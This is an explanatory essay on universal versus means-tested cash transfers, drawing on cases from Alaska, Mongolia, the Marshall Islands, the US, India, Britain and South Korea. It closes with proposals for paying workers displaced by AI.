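Alaska's legislators normally approve a total that officials then divide among recipients, but in 2025 they wrote a payment of exactly $1,000 into the budget (Juneau Empire, *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). The old formula would have produced more than $3,000. The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 of energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

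Sabbatini reports that Alaska's 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. It was $1,000, the same as the first payment in 1982, when that amount bought roughly three times as much. Alaska has never introduced an income test. It saved money by paying everyone less, so families that depend on the dividend lost the same amount as families that spend it on a holiday.

### Mongolia: the same benefit under both rules

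Mongolia has switched its child benefit between targeted and universal payment several times. The governing party and the main opposition made rival promises of child benefits before the 2004 election, when the state's mining revenue was starting to rise. The Child Money Programme began in January 2005, paying 3,000 tugrik (about $2.70) a month per child to families that a proxy means test classified as poor. It reached some 350,000 children, according to the consultancy Development Pathways.

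In July 2006 Mongolia extended its Child Money benefit to all children. From February 2010 to June 2012, the government instead paid every citizen, including adults, through a Human Development Fund financed from mining. The promised payments exceeded mining revenue, and the government borrowed to cover the difference. Child Money returned in October 2012 at 20,000 tugrik a month, again for all children.

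Mongolia brought back targeting in 2016, when lower mineral prices had left the government short of money. It then sought loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which wanted the benefit limited to poorer families. When revenue exceeded forecasts, Mongolia suspended targeting and paid all children. The IMF withheld its loans, although targeting was apparently the only condition Mongolia had not met. It refused a compromise of 80% coverage, and the two sides settled on 60%, according to Development Pathways, which favours universal benefits.

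The pandemic led Mongolia to reverse its policy again. The government resumed paying all children and increased the benefit fivefold to 100,000 tugrik, about $35.50. UNICEF said in *Child money for every child* (December 2023) that it had helped persuade Mongolia to reinstate the universal programme.

| Date | Intended recipients | Children reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Children in families classified as poor | About 350,000 |
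| End of 2015 | All children | More than 1 million, nearly 100% |
| 2018 | 60% of children | Limited to about 60% |
| Pandemic | All children | 1.2 million, 96.6% |

The figure for 2015 comes from the Social Protection Toolbox's *Mongolia's Child Money Programme* and the pandemic figure from PreventionWeb's *Mongolia*.

These figures cover all children, but they also put bounds on how many poor children each version missed. If 40% of children were poor during the pandemic, and all of the 3.4% who received nothing were among them, the programme would still have reached more than 91% of poor children. In 2005 it reached only a little over a third of all children. About 36% of the population was poor then, and poverty was more common among children, so some poor children would have been left out even if the test had selected only poor children.

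The 60% limit was high enough to include every poor child, but proxy means tests are too inaccurate to identify them all, so the universal version almost certainly reached more of them.

Mongolia could have paid each remaining child two-thirds more on the same budget when it cut coverage to 60%. But the benefit stayed at 20,000 tugrik, so the savings went to the state budget and the poor children who still received it gained nothing. The simulations that favour targeting assume the government passes the savings on to recipients.

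Inflation and a weaker currency also made Mongolia's benefit worth less. It stayed at 20,000 tugrik from 2012 until the pandemic, while its value fell from about $10 to about $7.

UNICEF's *No child benefit, no school supplies* describes how narrowing child benefit affected Gurvanbulag, a remote district of 2,200 people where few have a regular income. Families buy food on credit, and some herders repay the shop only once a year, after selling their cashmere. Child benefit had been the most common state benefit there, and families received it every month.

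The World Bank found that Mongolia's Child Money programme, even when it is universal, gives a disproportionate share of its money to poor families because they tend to have more children. The country's only programme solely for the poor, which provides food stamps, reached only a small share of them and paid too little to reduce the poverty gap by much. Its small budget explains at least some of the low coverage.

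### Marshall Islands: a basic income for scattered islands

The Marshall Islands began paying a national basic income, called Enra, in late November 2025. The money comes from a trust fund created under the country's agreements with the United States, which tested nuclear weapons there in the 1940s and 1950s. Every citizen living in the country qualifies, whatever their income, but the scheme excludes foreign residents and the many Marshallese who have moved to the United States.

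The first payment was about $200 per person, and further payments are due every quarter. People can choose a bank deposit, a cheque or a digital currency sent to a government-backed wallet on their phone, according to a Guardian report republished by PINA, a Pacific news association. The digital currency, USDM1, is backed by US government bonds, which are meant to keep its value steady against the dollar. The Stellar Development Foundation, which promotes the network that carries USDM1, paid for the currency's development.

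Bank deposits, cheques and digital wallets suit different people. Banks have been withdrawing from the Pacific, which makes deposits harder to use on remote islands. A cheque has to travel by boat or plane, and somebody has to cash it. A digital wallet avoids both problems but requires a phone, a connection and a shop that accepts the currency or exchanges it for cash.

Enra, the Marshall Islands' universal payment, is for the country's more than 33,000 citizens, according to RNZ's *Marshall Islands introduces world's first crypto-based universal income scheme*, but that figure is not a count of those who have received it. Enra pays individuals instead of households, which could give women more control over money, though the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, notes that this depends on who controls the account or wallet.

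Paying $800 a year to 33,000 people costs the Marshall Islands about $26 million a year, close to a tenth of its GDP. A later account, *Universal Basic Income in RMI*, puts the payment at roughly $212 a quarter. The government has not narrowed the scheme, but it is only a year old. Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, emphasises that the law makes the scheme permanent, but Alaska's formula was also law. The Lowy Institute warns that the country has very little room to adjust its budget.

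### Whom a universal payment misses

The universal schemes that Kidd and Athias audited missed between 1% and 8% of the people they were meant for. A government that no longer asks about income still misses people at each of four steps: finding out that they exist, recording them only once, sending the money somewhere they can collect it, and making sure the right person collects it.

The United States had trouble identifying everyone eligible for its pandemic payments. From 2020 it sent three rounds, worth up to $3,200 in total for most eligible adults, with extra for dependants. The payments were not fully universal because they shrank and then stopped at higher incomes, but people needed no minimum income to qualify. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, sent most of the money using details from tax returns. People with very little income often do not have to file a return,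 so many of the poorest Americans were missing from the agency's main list.

About 165 million people received stimulus payments, according to *Stimulus Checks* (2022) by GAO, the federal audit office. In 2020 officials used other records to find and contact around 9 million people who had not filed tax returns but might be eligible. In May 2021 the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) identified potentially 10 million eligible people, but the IRS had no plans to contact them. If all 10 million were eligible and never received anything, the payments missed about 6% of those entitled to them. The true share may be lower, since some of them may have been ineligible or claimed later.

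GAO found that first-time filers, homeless people, people without bank accounts or good internet access, and families with mixed immigration status were also likely to have trouble getting their money on time. They could still claim it on a tax return until the final deadline in April 2025.

Other government agencies already had records of many people the IRS could not find. The California Policy Lab warned in *The Stimulus Gap* (2022) that Californians enrolled in safety-net programmes could miss billions of dollars in pandemic payments. The state had their names and addresses from their applications. Government lists for targeted benefits can therefore help deliver a universal payment, if the law allows agencies to share them.

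Some people on the list were still paid the wrong amount. The IRS's online form for non-filers failed to count the children of about 445,000 people, who were underpaid as a result, according to Tax Notes' *Chief Counsel Advice Enabled Stimulus for the Dead, GAO Says* (2020). TIGTA (2025) identified 644,705 people who may have been owed a total of $1.6 billion from the third round of payments. Most had a taxpayer number issued to people without a Social Security number and had not been paid for an eligible dependant. The IRS had considered nearly all of those cases for payment by September 2021.

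Tax records also led to overpayments. The IRS sent $1.4 billion to more than a million dead people in the first months, after its lawyers approved payments to anyone who had filed a return for 2018 or 2019. In the third round it made more than 1.2 million payments, worth $1.9 billion, to people who may not have been eligible. Some were non-residents, and others were paid twice because they had changed their filing status, for example from joint to single.

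Removing duplicate and invented names without removing real people is hard, especially when few of the names are false. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 names on a list are false. A check that catches 90% of the false names and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones will flag 18 false names and 49 real ones. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged names will belong to real people, even though the check classified about 95% of all names correctly.

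Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, made this kind of mistake with its ration cards, which entitle poor households to cheap grain. The programme is targeted, but a universal payment would face the same problem of proving identity. Between 2016 and 2018 the state cancelled cards it believed belonged to "ghost beneficiaries". The Wire reported that, in a sample survey, close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. Some of those households may have lost their entitlement for other reasons, so the share of wrongful cancellations could be lower.

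The state also began to require a fingerprint check when people collected their grain, because shopkeepers had often recorded sales that never took place and sold the grain elsewhere. A member of the household places a finger on a machine in the shop, which checks the print against the central database of Aadhaar, India's national identity system. The check can fail if nobody has linked the household's card to an Aadhaar number, if manual work has worn down the person's fingerprints, or if the shop has no signal. The only member whose number is linked may also be away or too ill to travel.

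Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state to introduce the requirement in randomly chosen areas first, in an experiment covering about 15 million beneficiaries. On its own, the requirement did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing, and it made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their card received about 10% less than similar households in areas without the requirement.

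The fingerprint check did not stop theft, because most dealers had not been inventing customers. A dealer can confirm a customer's identity correctly and still hand over less grain than the household is due.

In 2017 the state began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and deducted that amount from the next month's delivery. Less grain went missing, but households also received less. Some dealers had already sold the grain that the records showed as still in stock, so they had too little for their customers. Officials soon abandoned the policy.

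The economists disagree about what this second stage shows. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi argue that it was too brief to change their overall verdict that the fingerprint requirement brought "pain without gain". Muralidharan and his co-authors defend their finding that it reduced theft, but accept that it caused greater hardship. The evidence on the fingerprint check alone is stronger, because the state introduced it in randomly chosen areas. The policy on leftover stock began everywhere at about the same time, so its effects can only be estimated by comparing the months before and after it began.

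Muralidharan and colleagues recommend that any biometric system include a fallback that works offline, so that no one goes home without food because a scan failed. They also advise governments to use the technology to make benefits easier to collect before trying to save money with it. For a cash dividend, the fallback could be a cheque or an over-the-counter payment from a clerk who can accept another form of identification. This would allow some fraud, but because a universal scheme has no income limit, a cheat could gain only by collecting a second payment or someone else's.

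## Paying everyone and recovering the money from the well-off through tax

In the simulations for Indonesia, Peru and the nine African countries, well-off households kept all of their universal payment. A government with a working income tax can instead pay everyone and tax the money back from people who do not need it. This can leave each household with exactly the same amount as a means-tested payment would.

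### Two schemes with the same result

Suppose one government pays every adult $10,000 a year and taxes all their other income at 25%. Another government pays the full $10,000 only to adults with no other income and reduces the payment by 25 cents for each dollar of income, so it reaches zero at $40,000. It taxes only income above $40,000, also at 25%.

| Income | Universal payment | Tax with universal payment | Means-tested payment | Tax with means-tested payment | Net gain or loss in both schemes |
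|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 | +$5,000 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $80,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |

The universal and means-tested schemes leave a person with the same net amount at every income. If B is the full payment, t the rate and y the person's income, the net amount under the universal scheme is B − ty. Below the cut-off of B/t, the means-tested scheme pays exactly B − ty. Above it, the person pays tax of t(y − B/t), which equals ty − B, so the net amount is again B − ty.

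The incentive to work is also the same, since anyone who earns another dollar keeps 75 cents of it. Hanna and Olken point out that the taxes needed to finance a basic income can discourage work, although supporters sometimes argue that a basic income cannot do so because the payment does not shrink as people earn more.

The schemes match only because the withdrawal rate and the two tax rates are all 25%. If the second government withdrew 50 cents per dollar, its payment would end at earnings of $20,000 and cost less. But someone earning $20,000 would lose the $5,000 they get in the table, and people earning less would keep only half of each extra dollar. Several benefits that shrink at once as earnings rise can have a similar effect. According to *Evidence Base for the Costs of Poverty Targeting*, a section of the World Bank's book on targeting, American families who receive food assistance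 and earn between 150% and 200% of the poverty line lose between 22 and 51 cents of an extra dollar to taxes and benefit withdrawal.

Judged by spending alone, the universal scheme looks as if it costs nearly three times as much as the means-tested one. For the four people in the table, the universal scheme spends $40,000 and collects $35,000 in tax, while the means-tested one spends $15,000 and collects $10,000. Both need another $5,000, which could come from an investment fund.

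In *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich (If You Must)*, Mankiw (2019) described a similar pair of plans to a group of Harvard undergraduates, with a payment of $1,000 a month and a rate of 20%. More than 90% preferred the means-tested plan, mainly because it required less tax and gave nothing to billionaires. He argues that anyone who likes one plan should like the other, and that the universal one is easier to run.

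### Timing, paperwork and debts

The equivalence between means-tested and universal payments holds for people's finances after a full year, once every payment and tax bill is correct. Before then, the schemes can treat people very differently. A means-tested scheme requires poor people to apply and prove their income. With a universal payment, employers can deduct the tax from wages, and a labourer with irregular cash jobs gets the money even if he has no payslips.

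A means-testing office also has to establish income before it pays. Suppose a woman who earned $80,000 last year loses her job at the end of June. If the office uses the previous year's income, she gets nothing for the rest of this year. She gets nothing next year either, because she earned $40,000 before losing her job, and the payment reaches zero at that income. Under the universal scheme, she receives about $833 a month throughout, including after her wages and the tax on them stop.

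Using current income avoids that delay but can create debts. Suppose a man expects to earn $20,000 this year, so the office pays him $5,000 in monthly instalments. In July he finds a better job, and he ends the year with $40,000. At that income he was not entitled to any payment, so he owes back the $5,000, which he has probably spent. Under the universal scheme, his employer would have deducted $10,000 in tax over the year, cancelling out his payment, and he would owe nothing.

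Britain's former tax credits worked much like the first of these schemes, and many families had to repay money after their incomes rose. Universal Credit, which replaced them, uses each month's earnings instead. This prevents many year-end debts but makes payments less predictable. A worker paid every four weeks will sometimes have two paydays in one month and so receive less benefit.

The two schemes also differ in who loses from mistakes. If a means-testing office wrongly rejects a claim, a poor person goes without money until someone corrects the decision, whereas the state bears the loss if a tax office fails to collect what a high earner owes. Someone who hides an income of $80,000 gains $20,000 under either scheme, but under the means-tested one, half of that gain requires a false claim for benefit.

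### Where most people pay no income tax

Taxing the payment back does not work in countries like Indonesia and Peru, where 87.5% and 79% of workers, respectively, fall below the income tax threshold. If everyone received $20 a month, a worker at the 5th percentile of income would keep all of it, and so would one at the 70th. Iran had the same difficulty in 2010 because it lacked income data.

The few people who pay income tax would also face a heavy bill. If 12 workers in every 100 financed $20 a month for all 100, they would each pay an average of $167 a month. Hanna and Olken warn that such a tax could do disproportionate economic damage if it fell on especially productive people and companies. Foreign aid could not replace the tax in a country like Indonesia, because tax revenue in lower-middle-income countries was about 14 times as large as aid in 2010.

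Returns from an investment fund could pay for the transfer without that tax, but they would not recover any of the money from the well-off. A household at the 70th percentile would still keep as much of the transfer as one at the 5th.

Consumption taxes reach many more people. Hanna and Olken report that income taxes and import duties raise about 42% of tax revenue in low- and middle-income countries, and consumption taxes raise the rest. A 10% tax on spending would recover $5 of the $20 payment from a household that spends $50 a month and $15 from one that spends $150. This helps, but the poorest households pay too, and the government cannot easily set a higher rate for richer ones.

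A proxy means test partly makes up for the missing income data. Each household gets all or nothing, but poorer households are more likely to pass, so the average payment falls as income rises. Suppose the payment is $10 a month, and the test passes 60% of households with a monthly income of $50 and 40% of those with $60. The average payment falls from $6 to $4, so a household with an extra $10 of income loses $2 of the payment on average, like a 20% tax.

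Hanna and Olken note that a more accurate test would make this drop steeper and might therefore discourage work more. How much people respond is unclear. The World Bank considers the risk small in most developing countries, where few programmes reduce payments as income rises or reassess households often.

### Excluding only the richest

South Africa's grants for children and older people use a simple means test to exclude the better-off, an approach that Kidd and Athias call "affluence testing". Each grant reaches more than 70% of its age group. The Old Age Grant missed 8% of its intended recipients, and the Child Support Grant missed 13%. Neither had a measurable exclusion error among the poorest fifth.

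High coverage explains part of this result, since even random selection would have missed somewhat less than 30%. The grants still missed a much smaller share. A poor household's income is far below a high cut-off, so a moderate mistake about that income does not change the decision.

The drawback is that excluding only a few people saves little. With a budget of $2,000 for 100 households, leaving out the richest ten would raise the payment to each remaining household from $20 to $22.22.

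#### Britain's child benefit charge

Britain pays child benefit to families with high incomes but taxes it back through the High Income Child Benefit Charge, which began in January 2013. The charge first started at an income of £50,000 and took back the whole benefit at £60,000. Since April 2024 it has taken back 1% of the benefit for every £200 of income above £60,000, reaching the whole benefit at £80,000. Britain has since applied a similar approach to its winter fuel payment for pensioners.

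LITRG, a British group that gives guidance on tax, describes a couple who received £3,148.60 in child benefit for 2025/26. The partner with the higher income, £65,000, owes a charge of £787. Between £60,000 and £80,000, each extra pound of that partner's income costs the family nearly 16p of benefit, on top of ordinary income tax. Under the old rules it would have cost about 31p.

The charge depends on the income of the higher earner in a couple, because Britain taxes people individually. Two parents who each earn £59,000 keep the whole benefit, while a family with a single earner on £80,000 loses all of it. A test of household income would treat these families more fairly, but the tax office would have to combine the incomes of every couple.

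Recovering the money afterwards has also caused debts. *'I had never heard of it'*, an article by the consumer organisation Which?, describes parents who received unexpected tax bills and fines. About 355,000 parents repaid £405 million in 2020–21. Since October 2025 parents have been able to pay through deductions from their wages or pension, but fewer than one in ten eligible families had signed up, according to MoneyWeek's *Thousands of families hit by Child Benefit tax charge*. A universal payment therefore avoids surprise bills only if the government collects the tax as people earn.

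Families can avoid the charge by opting out of the payments, and 685,000 had done so as of August 2025, according to *Child Benefit Statistics* (2026) from HMRC, Britain's tax authority. Others never claim. The share of eligible children whose families claim, including families that then opt out of payment, fell from 97% in 2012 to 87% in 2025. HMRC thinks the charge is probably the main reason, although the pandemic may also have contributed.

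Many of these families would have had to repay the full amount, so they may not have lost money. But the benefit does not start automatically if a parent loses a well-paid job. LITRG suggests that families who opted out may want to restart and backdate their payments if their income falls. Claiming also gives a parent credits towards their state pension until the child is 12, and a parent who never claims can miss these.

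The income threshold also affects more people over time if the government does not raise it with wages. It stayed at £50,000 for 11 years. The 2024 change reduced the number of people liable from 437,000 to an estimated 310,000, but this has begun to rise again. Professional Paraplanner's *Rising incomes sees more families dragged into high income child benefit charge* (2026) reports a forecast of 378,000 liable families by 2030/31.

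#### South Korea's consumption coupons

In 2025, South Korea issued two rounds of consumption coupons within a few months, which people could spend at local businesses. The first round was for the whole population, and 98.9% of eligible people had applied by the last day of applications, according to Asia Economy's *Day-of-the-Week Application System in First Week... 100,000 Won Payment*. The second round excluded the richest and gave 100,000 won (about $67) per person to roughly the bottom 90%.

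Officials first excluded households with property worth more than 1.2 billion won for tax purposes or financial income above 20 million won in 2024. They expected this to remove 2.48 million people, according to Asia Economy's *We Even Visited Homes, but 'No Need'... 560,000 People Declined Consumption Coupons*. They assessed everyone else by monthly health insurance premiums, which rise with income. The limit for employees was 220,000 won for someone living alone and 510,000 won for a household of four, or 600,000 won if that household had two earners.

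The payment dropped straight to zero above the limit. A family of four with premiums of 510,000 won received 400,000 won in coupons, while a similar family just above the limit received nothing. Britain's taper avoids such a sudden loss, but it raises the tax rate over a range of incomes.

About five million fewer people were eligible for the second round than for the first, which saved roughly 490 billion won, or a tenth of what a second universal round would have cost. Asia Economy's *97.5% Apply for Second Round of Consumer Coupons... 4.45 Trillion Won Distributed* reports that 44.53 million people applied. About 1.1 million eligible people did not, around twice as many as in the first round. Some may have wrongly assumed they were too rich to qualify, while others may not have bothered because the payment was smaller.

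The second round drew 168,000 appeals, about 25,000 of them over insurance premiums, according to Herald Business. In 2026 the government limited a new payment, meant to help with high fuel prices, to the bottom 70%. People filed 134,000 appeals in the first ten days, including 28,000 about premiums. Officials had processed 106,000 of the appeals and upheld 93,000, or 88%. Many appeals concerned newborn babies, people returning from abroad or changes in whether a household officially counted as poor, so the 88% is not the error rate of the income test.

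The lower cut-off probably made disputes more common because more households have incomes near the 70th percentile than near the 90th, so a small change in pay can move more of them across the line.

Old data made matters worse. The 2026 payment used March premiums, as Busan Metropolitan City (2026) announced. But according to Asia Economy's *I Was Happy About My Pay Raise* (2026), the national insurer did not settle its accounts for 2025 pay changes until April, when 10.35 million employees whose pay had risen owed an average of 219,000 won more. The March premiums therefore did not reflect what many employees had earned in 2025, let alone a recent loss of income.

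A relief payment in South Korea in 2021 drew an average of 13,000 objections a day. Jang and Moon, in *Exceeded Insurance Premium Criteria, Why Me?*, describe a 41-year-old office worker who did not qualify, although he had been unemployed until April that year and started a job in May. If the government had paid everyone and recovered the money through that year's income tax, his tax bill would have reflected the months without pay.

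## Paying only people who lose work to AI

South Korea's insurance premiums and Britain's tax returns reflect past earnings, so a test based on them can miss someone who has just lost a job. A government could instead base eligibility on job loss and pay only people who have lost work to AI.

Paying only people who lose work to AI would direct the money to those who bear the loss, and it would cost far less than paying everyone. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes a scenario in which AI displaces about 3 million Americans at any given time, out of a labour force of roughly 170 million. Paying each displaced worker $1,000 a month would cost $36 billion a year, compared with about $2 trillion for the whole labour force.

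The losses can also last for years. A decade after American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, former operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working, according to research that Dynan and colleagues review. Another study they cite estimates that people who lose jobs to new technology suffer larger long-term falls in earnings than people who lose them for other reasons.

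### Deciding that AI took the job

To decide who qualifies, an official has to judge whether a claimant would still have the work if nobody had adopted AI. The employer knows most about why the work ended, but its account may be unreliable. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* describes "AI washing", in which a company cuts staff to save money and then attributes the cuts to AI to please shareholders.

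How the programme is funded could also affect what employers report. According to 凤凰网's *美国左右两翼第一次握手，目标直指AI巨头的股权* (2026), Democratic legislators in New York proposed a levy in January 2026 on companies that lay people off because of AI. Such a levy would give employers a reason to attribute layoffs to other causes, whereas a benefit funded from general taxes gives them no reason to dispute a former worker's claim.

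Many people who lose work to AI have no layoff to report. For example, an insurer with 100 claims handlers might lose 15 each year to other jobs or retirement. If it buys an AI system and stops replacing them, only 55 remain after three years, though it has dismissed nobody. The 45 people it would have hired have lost work to AI, but they cannot know this, and the insurer cannot identify them.

Losing work to AI may already be common. Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month to people* cites three Stanford economists who found a 13% drop in employment since 2022 among early-career workers in the fields most exposed to AI.

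A freelance translator poses a different problem. Suppose five of her eight clients stop sending work over a year. One now uses AI, one has gone bankrupt, one has hired a cheaper translator who uses AI, and two never explain. Her income has fallen by more than half, but she has no dismissal date and no employer to confirm the cause.

People can also lose work because of AI used at another company. A travel agency that has never used AI might close a branch because an automated rival undercuts its prices. The agency could truthfully tell an official that it doesn't use AI, even though its staff lost their jobs because of it.

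Economists may be able to measure AI's total effect on an occupation without being able to identify anyone it displaced. Suppose 1,000 people in an occupation normally lose their jobs each year, and AI raises this to 1,300. An official examines all 1,300 claims and accepts those of 60% of the 300 people displaced by AI and 20% of the other 1,000. The programme pays 380 people, 200 of whom would have lost their jobs anyway. Its exclusion error is 40% and its inclusion error is 53%. Paying all 1,300 would eliminate the exclusion error but raise the inclusion error to 77%.

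### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a U.S. program that began in 1962, uses a similar test. It helps workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade, and it has served more than 5 million people since 1974, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024).

To make a claim, a group of workers, or someone acting for them, first petitioned the Department of Labor. An investigator decided whether trade had contributed to the layoffs and, if so, certified the group. Each worker then applied to a state agency for training, income support or other help. Because the department determined the cause for the whole group, individual workers did not have to prove that imports had eliminated their particular jobs.

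Groups of workers could qualify if their employer had moved work abroad, lost sales to imports, or supplied or bought from a firm that trade had harmed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2015). A similar rule for AI could cover the travel agents. But investigators of trade petitions could check import statistics, and customs offices don't record work done by software. The translator and the people the insurer never hired would still have no layoff to certify.

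The causes of job loss that qualified also changed with the law. When an older version applied from July 2021 to June 2022, more than 40,000 workers, many of them in services, became ineligible. So did about 23,000 production workers, because that version did not cover jobs moved to countries without a US free trade agreement, such as China.

#### How many eligible workers it reached

The department used to certify more than 100,000 workers a year, but certification only allowed them to apply. The programme had 6,886 participants in fiscal year 2023, but new certifications had stopped by then, so dividing that number by the earlier one would greatly understate normal take-up.

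Not everyone who qualified enrolled, however. The U.S. Department of Labor's annual report for 2023, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program*, says new outreach methods helped enrol thousands of people who already qualified through earlier certifications and layoffs. It also describes Alejandro, who lost his job when an Oregon timber mill closed in 2010. He spent several years on low pay before an employment office told him he was entitled to retraining, and he completed a nursing course in 2023.

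#### Training and wage insurance

About 77% of participants in 2023 found work within six months of leaving the programme, and on average they earned 6.5% more than before. These figures don't establish that the programme helped, because they don't include a comparison with similar workers who didn't take part. Wages in general had also risen in the meantime.

Research by the economist Benjamin Hyman provides better evidence. The department assigned petitions to investigators who differed in how readily they approved them, so similar groups could get different decisions largely by chance. Hyman compared the workers' later careers and found that training and the accompanying support increased employment, wages and earnings over the next decade, though the gain in annual earnings had faded by the end, as Dynan and colleagues report. Decisions in an AI programme could also depend on which official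 handled the case, especially as officials would have less evidence to go on.

Workers aged 50 or over could receive wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $38,000 one would have received $500 a month and reached the limit after 20 months. Unlike unemployment benefit, the payment began only once the person was working again.

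In two studies that Dynan and colleagues cite, workers eligible for wage insurance were more likely to find work, and their earnings rose in the short run. One of the studies found that their long-run earnings were not notably different from those of similar ineligible workers. These findings suggest that people settling for poor jobs was not a serious problem, though economists had feared that wage insurance would encourage it.

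Wage insurance also treats two people in the same job differently. A new colleague who has always earned $38,000 gets nothing.

#### The lapse

The programme began to close on 1 July 2022 under a termination clause in a 2015 law. The department could no longer certify new groups, and workers who lost their jobs after 30 June became ineligible even if the department had already certified their group. This affected about 1,925 people at Electrolux in Tennessee.

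Employers, unions and workers kept sending petitions to the U.S. Department of Labor, which had no power to investigate them. By December 2024 it held 995, covering an estimated 150,058 workers, though it would probably have rejected some of the petitions. Congress has continued to fund help for people already in the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), but in September 2026 the department still could not certify anyone new.

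### Paying without proof of the cause

Dynan and colleagues conclude that it could be especially hard to distinguish job losses caused by AI from others, because AI affects the whole economy at once. They also question whether it would be fair to help a clerk replaced by a chatbot but not one whose job moved abroad. They suggest that the government might choose to cover all laid-off workers, even if AI were the main reason for a new programme.

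That would cost more and could weaken the incentive to find work in thriving occupations. A compromise would be to look for signs of structural change, such as mass layoffs, falling employment in an occupation or a large drop in earnings after someone finds a new job. The table shows how several possible rules would apply to the earlier cases and two others, on the assumption that employment is falling in call centres, claims handling, translation and travel agencies.

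| Person | Proof that AI caused a layoff | Any layoff | Layoff of 50 or more | Shrinking occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five call-centre workers whose employer installs a chatbot | Qualifies if the employer confirms it | Qualifies | Misses out | Qualifies |
| Graduate the insurer would have hired | Misses out | Misses out | Misses out | Qualifies only if new entrants count |
| Translator who lost five clients | Misses out | Misses out | Misses out | Qualifies only if the self-employed count |
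| Travel agent whose branch closed | Qualifies only if a rival's use of AI counts | Qualifies | Depends on the branch's size | Qualifies |
| Factory worker whose plant moved abroad | Misses out | Qualifies | Qualifies if the plant was large | Depends on the occupation |

Of these rules, only one based on shrinking occupations could reach both the graduate and the translator. It would also pay people who lost work for reasons unrelated to AI, and officials would have to decide who counts as a member of an occupation. A graduate who has applied for three translation jobs has a weaker claim than one who trained for years, but the same application form would have to cover both.

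Covering every layoff is easier than covering only those caused by AI, because unemployment insurance already pays laid-off workers whether or not technology was responsible. It normally replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. But officials still check how much applicants earned and why they left their jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that only about 55% of applicants receive benefits. The system also excludes many freelancers, and 26 weeks may be too short for workers who must learn a new occupation.

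### A pilot for displaced workers

A small American charity project has been testing a personal payment, the AI Dividend, since late March 2026. Despite the name, donations fund the payment and only selected people receive it. Two nonprofits, What We Will and the AI Commons Project, run the project for people who have lost "pay, jobs, or opportunities to AI", according to a report quoted by BIEN (2026), an international basic income network. Applicants complete a survey, and the organisers decide who qualifies.

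The word "opportunities" makes this rule much broader than a test for layoffs. One recipient, Dean Grey, is a former truck driver who completed several coding courses and a short contract, then applied unsuccessfully for hundreds of jobs. Employers might have hired him before AI, but he could equally have failed to find work in an ordinary weak job market. A charity can give him the benefit of the doubt, but a public agency would need a rule that it could apply to millions of people and defend on appeal.

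At launch, the organisers promised $1,000 a month for a year without conditions. Business Insider's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* (2026) reports that by May they were paying up to $1,000 to nearly 50 people, and that one organiser called the programme "conditional" and limited to six to 12 months. The initial funding of $300,000 would cover $1,000 a month for 50 people for only six months. The organisers hope to distribute $3 million, partly by persuading AI companies to contribute.

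The pilot has not yet produced results on employment or income. Grey called the monthly payments "amazing" but credited his new confidence to the programme's structure, guidance and sense of community, so his experience is a poor guide to what cash alone would do. The group is also very small. Even with a comparison group of the same size, researchers could distinguish the programme's effect from chance only if it changed the share of people finding work by around 20 percentage points or more.

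### A trigger for the whole economy

A government can avoid judging individual cases by paying the public once AI has visibly harmed the labour market. In April 2026 Alex Bores, then a Democratic candidate for the US House of Representatives in New York, proposed an AI dividend of this kind. According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, the dividend would start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers".

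The money would come from a tax on AI use, changes to the tax treatment of AI investment, and warrants that would let the government buy shares in leading AI companies at a fixed price. The warrants would be valuable only if the companies did extremely well. Some of the revenue would go to training and government oversight of AI, and the rest to direct payments.

In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores lists three possible triggers: a sustained fall in labour force participation, a squeeze on wages in affected sectors, and rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching growth in jobs. He writes that the programme would respond to economic conditions, "not political discretion", but he gives no thresholds.

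Labour force participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, so it does not fall when someone loses a job and starts searching for another. It also fell in the United States from about 67% in 2000 to below 63% in 2023, partly because the population aged. A loosely written trigger based on this rate could have started payments long before AI had much effect. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 would remove most of the effect of ageing.

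The wage and productivity triggers would require someone to decide which sectors AI has affected and how much of the growth in productivity it caused. Those judgements about cause might be easier to make for a whole economy than for one travel agent, but they would still be necessary. The unemployment rate, which Anthropic uses to separate the stages of its own plan, is simpler to measure, but it can rise for reasons other than AI, as it did when a financial crisis pushed it to 10% in October 2009.

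Waiting for a sustained change also delays payments. Suppose participation starts to fall in October and crosses the threshold in January, and the law requires six months below it. The June figure would appear in July, and payments might begin in September. A woman who lost her job in October would have used up her 26 weeks of unemployment insurance in April, about five months before those payments began.

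A gradual change would take much longer to trigger payments. In the most severe scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, participation falls by four percentage points over three decades. If it fell steadily, a dividend triggered by a one-point fall would not start for seven and a half years. Displaced workers would get nothing from the dividend until then, and afterwards it could also pay people whose jobs were never at risk.

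Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes a combination that would reduce this delay. Everyone would receive a small dividend without waiting for a trigger, and it could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy. Workers displaced by AI would also get extended unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, but officials would still have to decide whom AI had displaced before providing these larger benefits.

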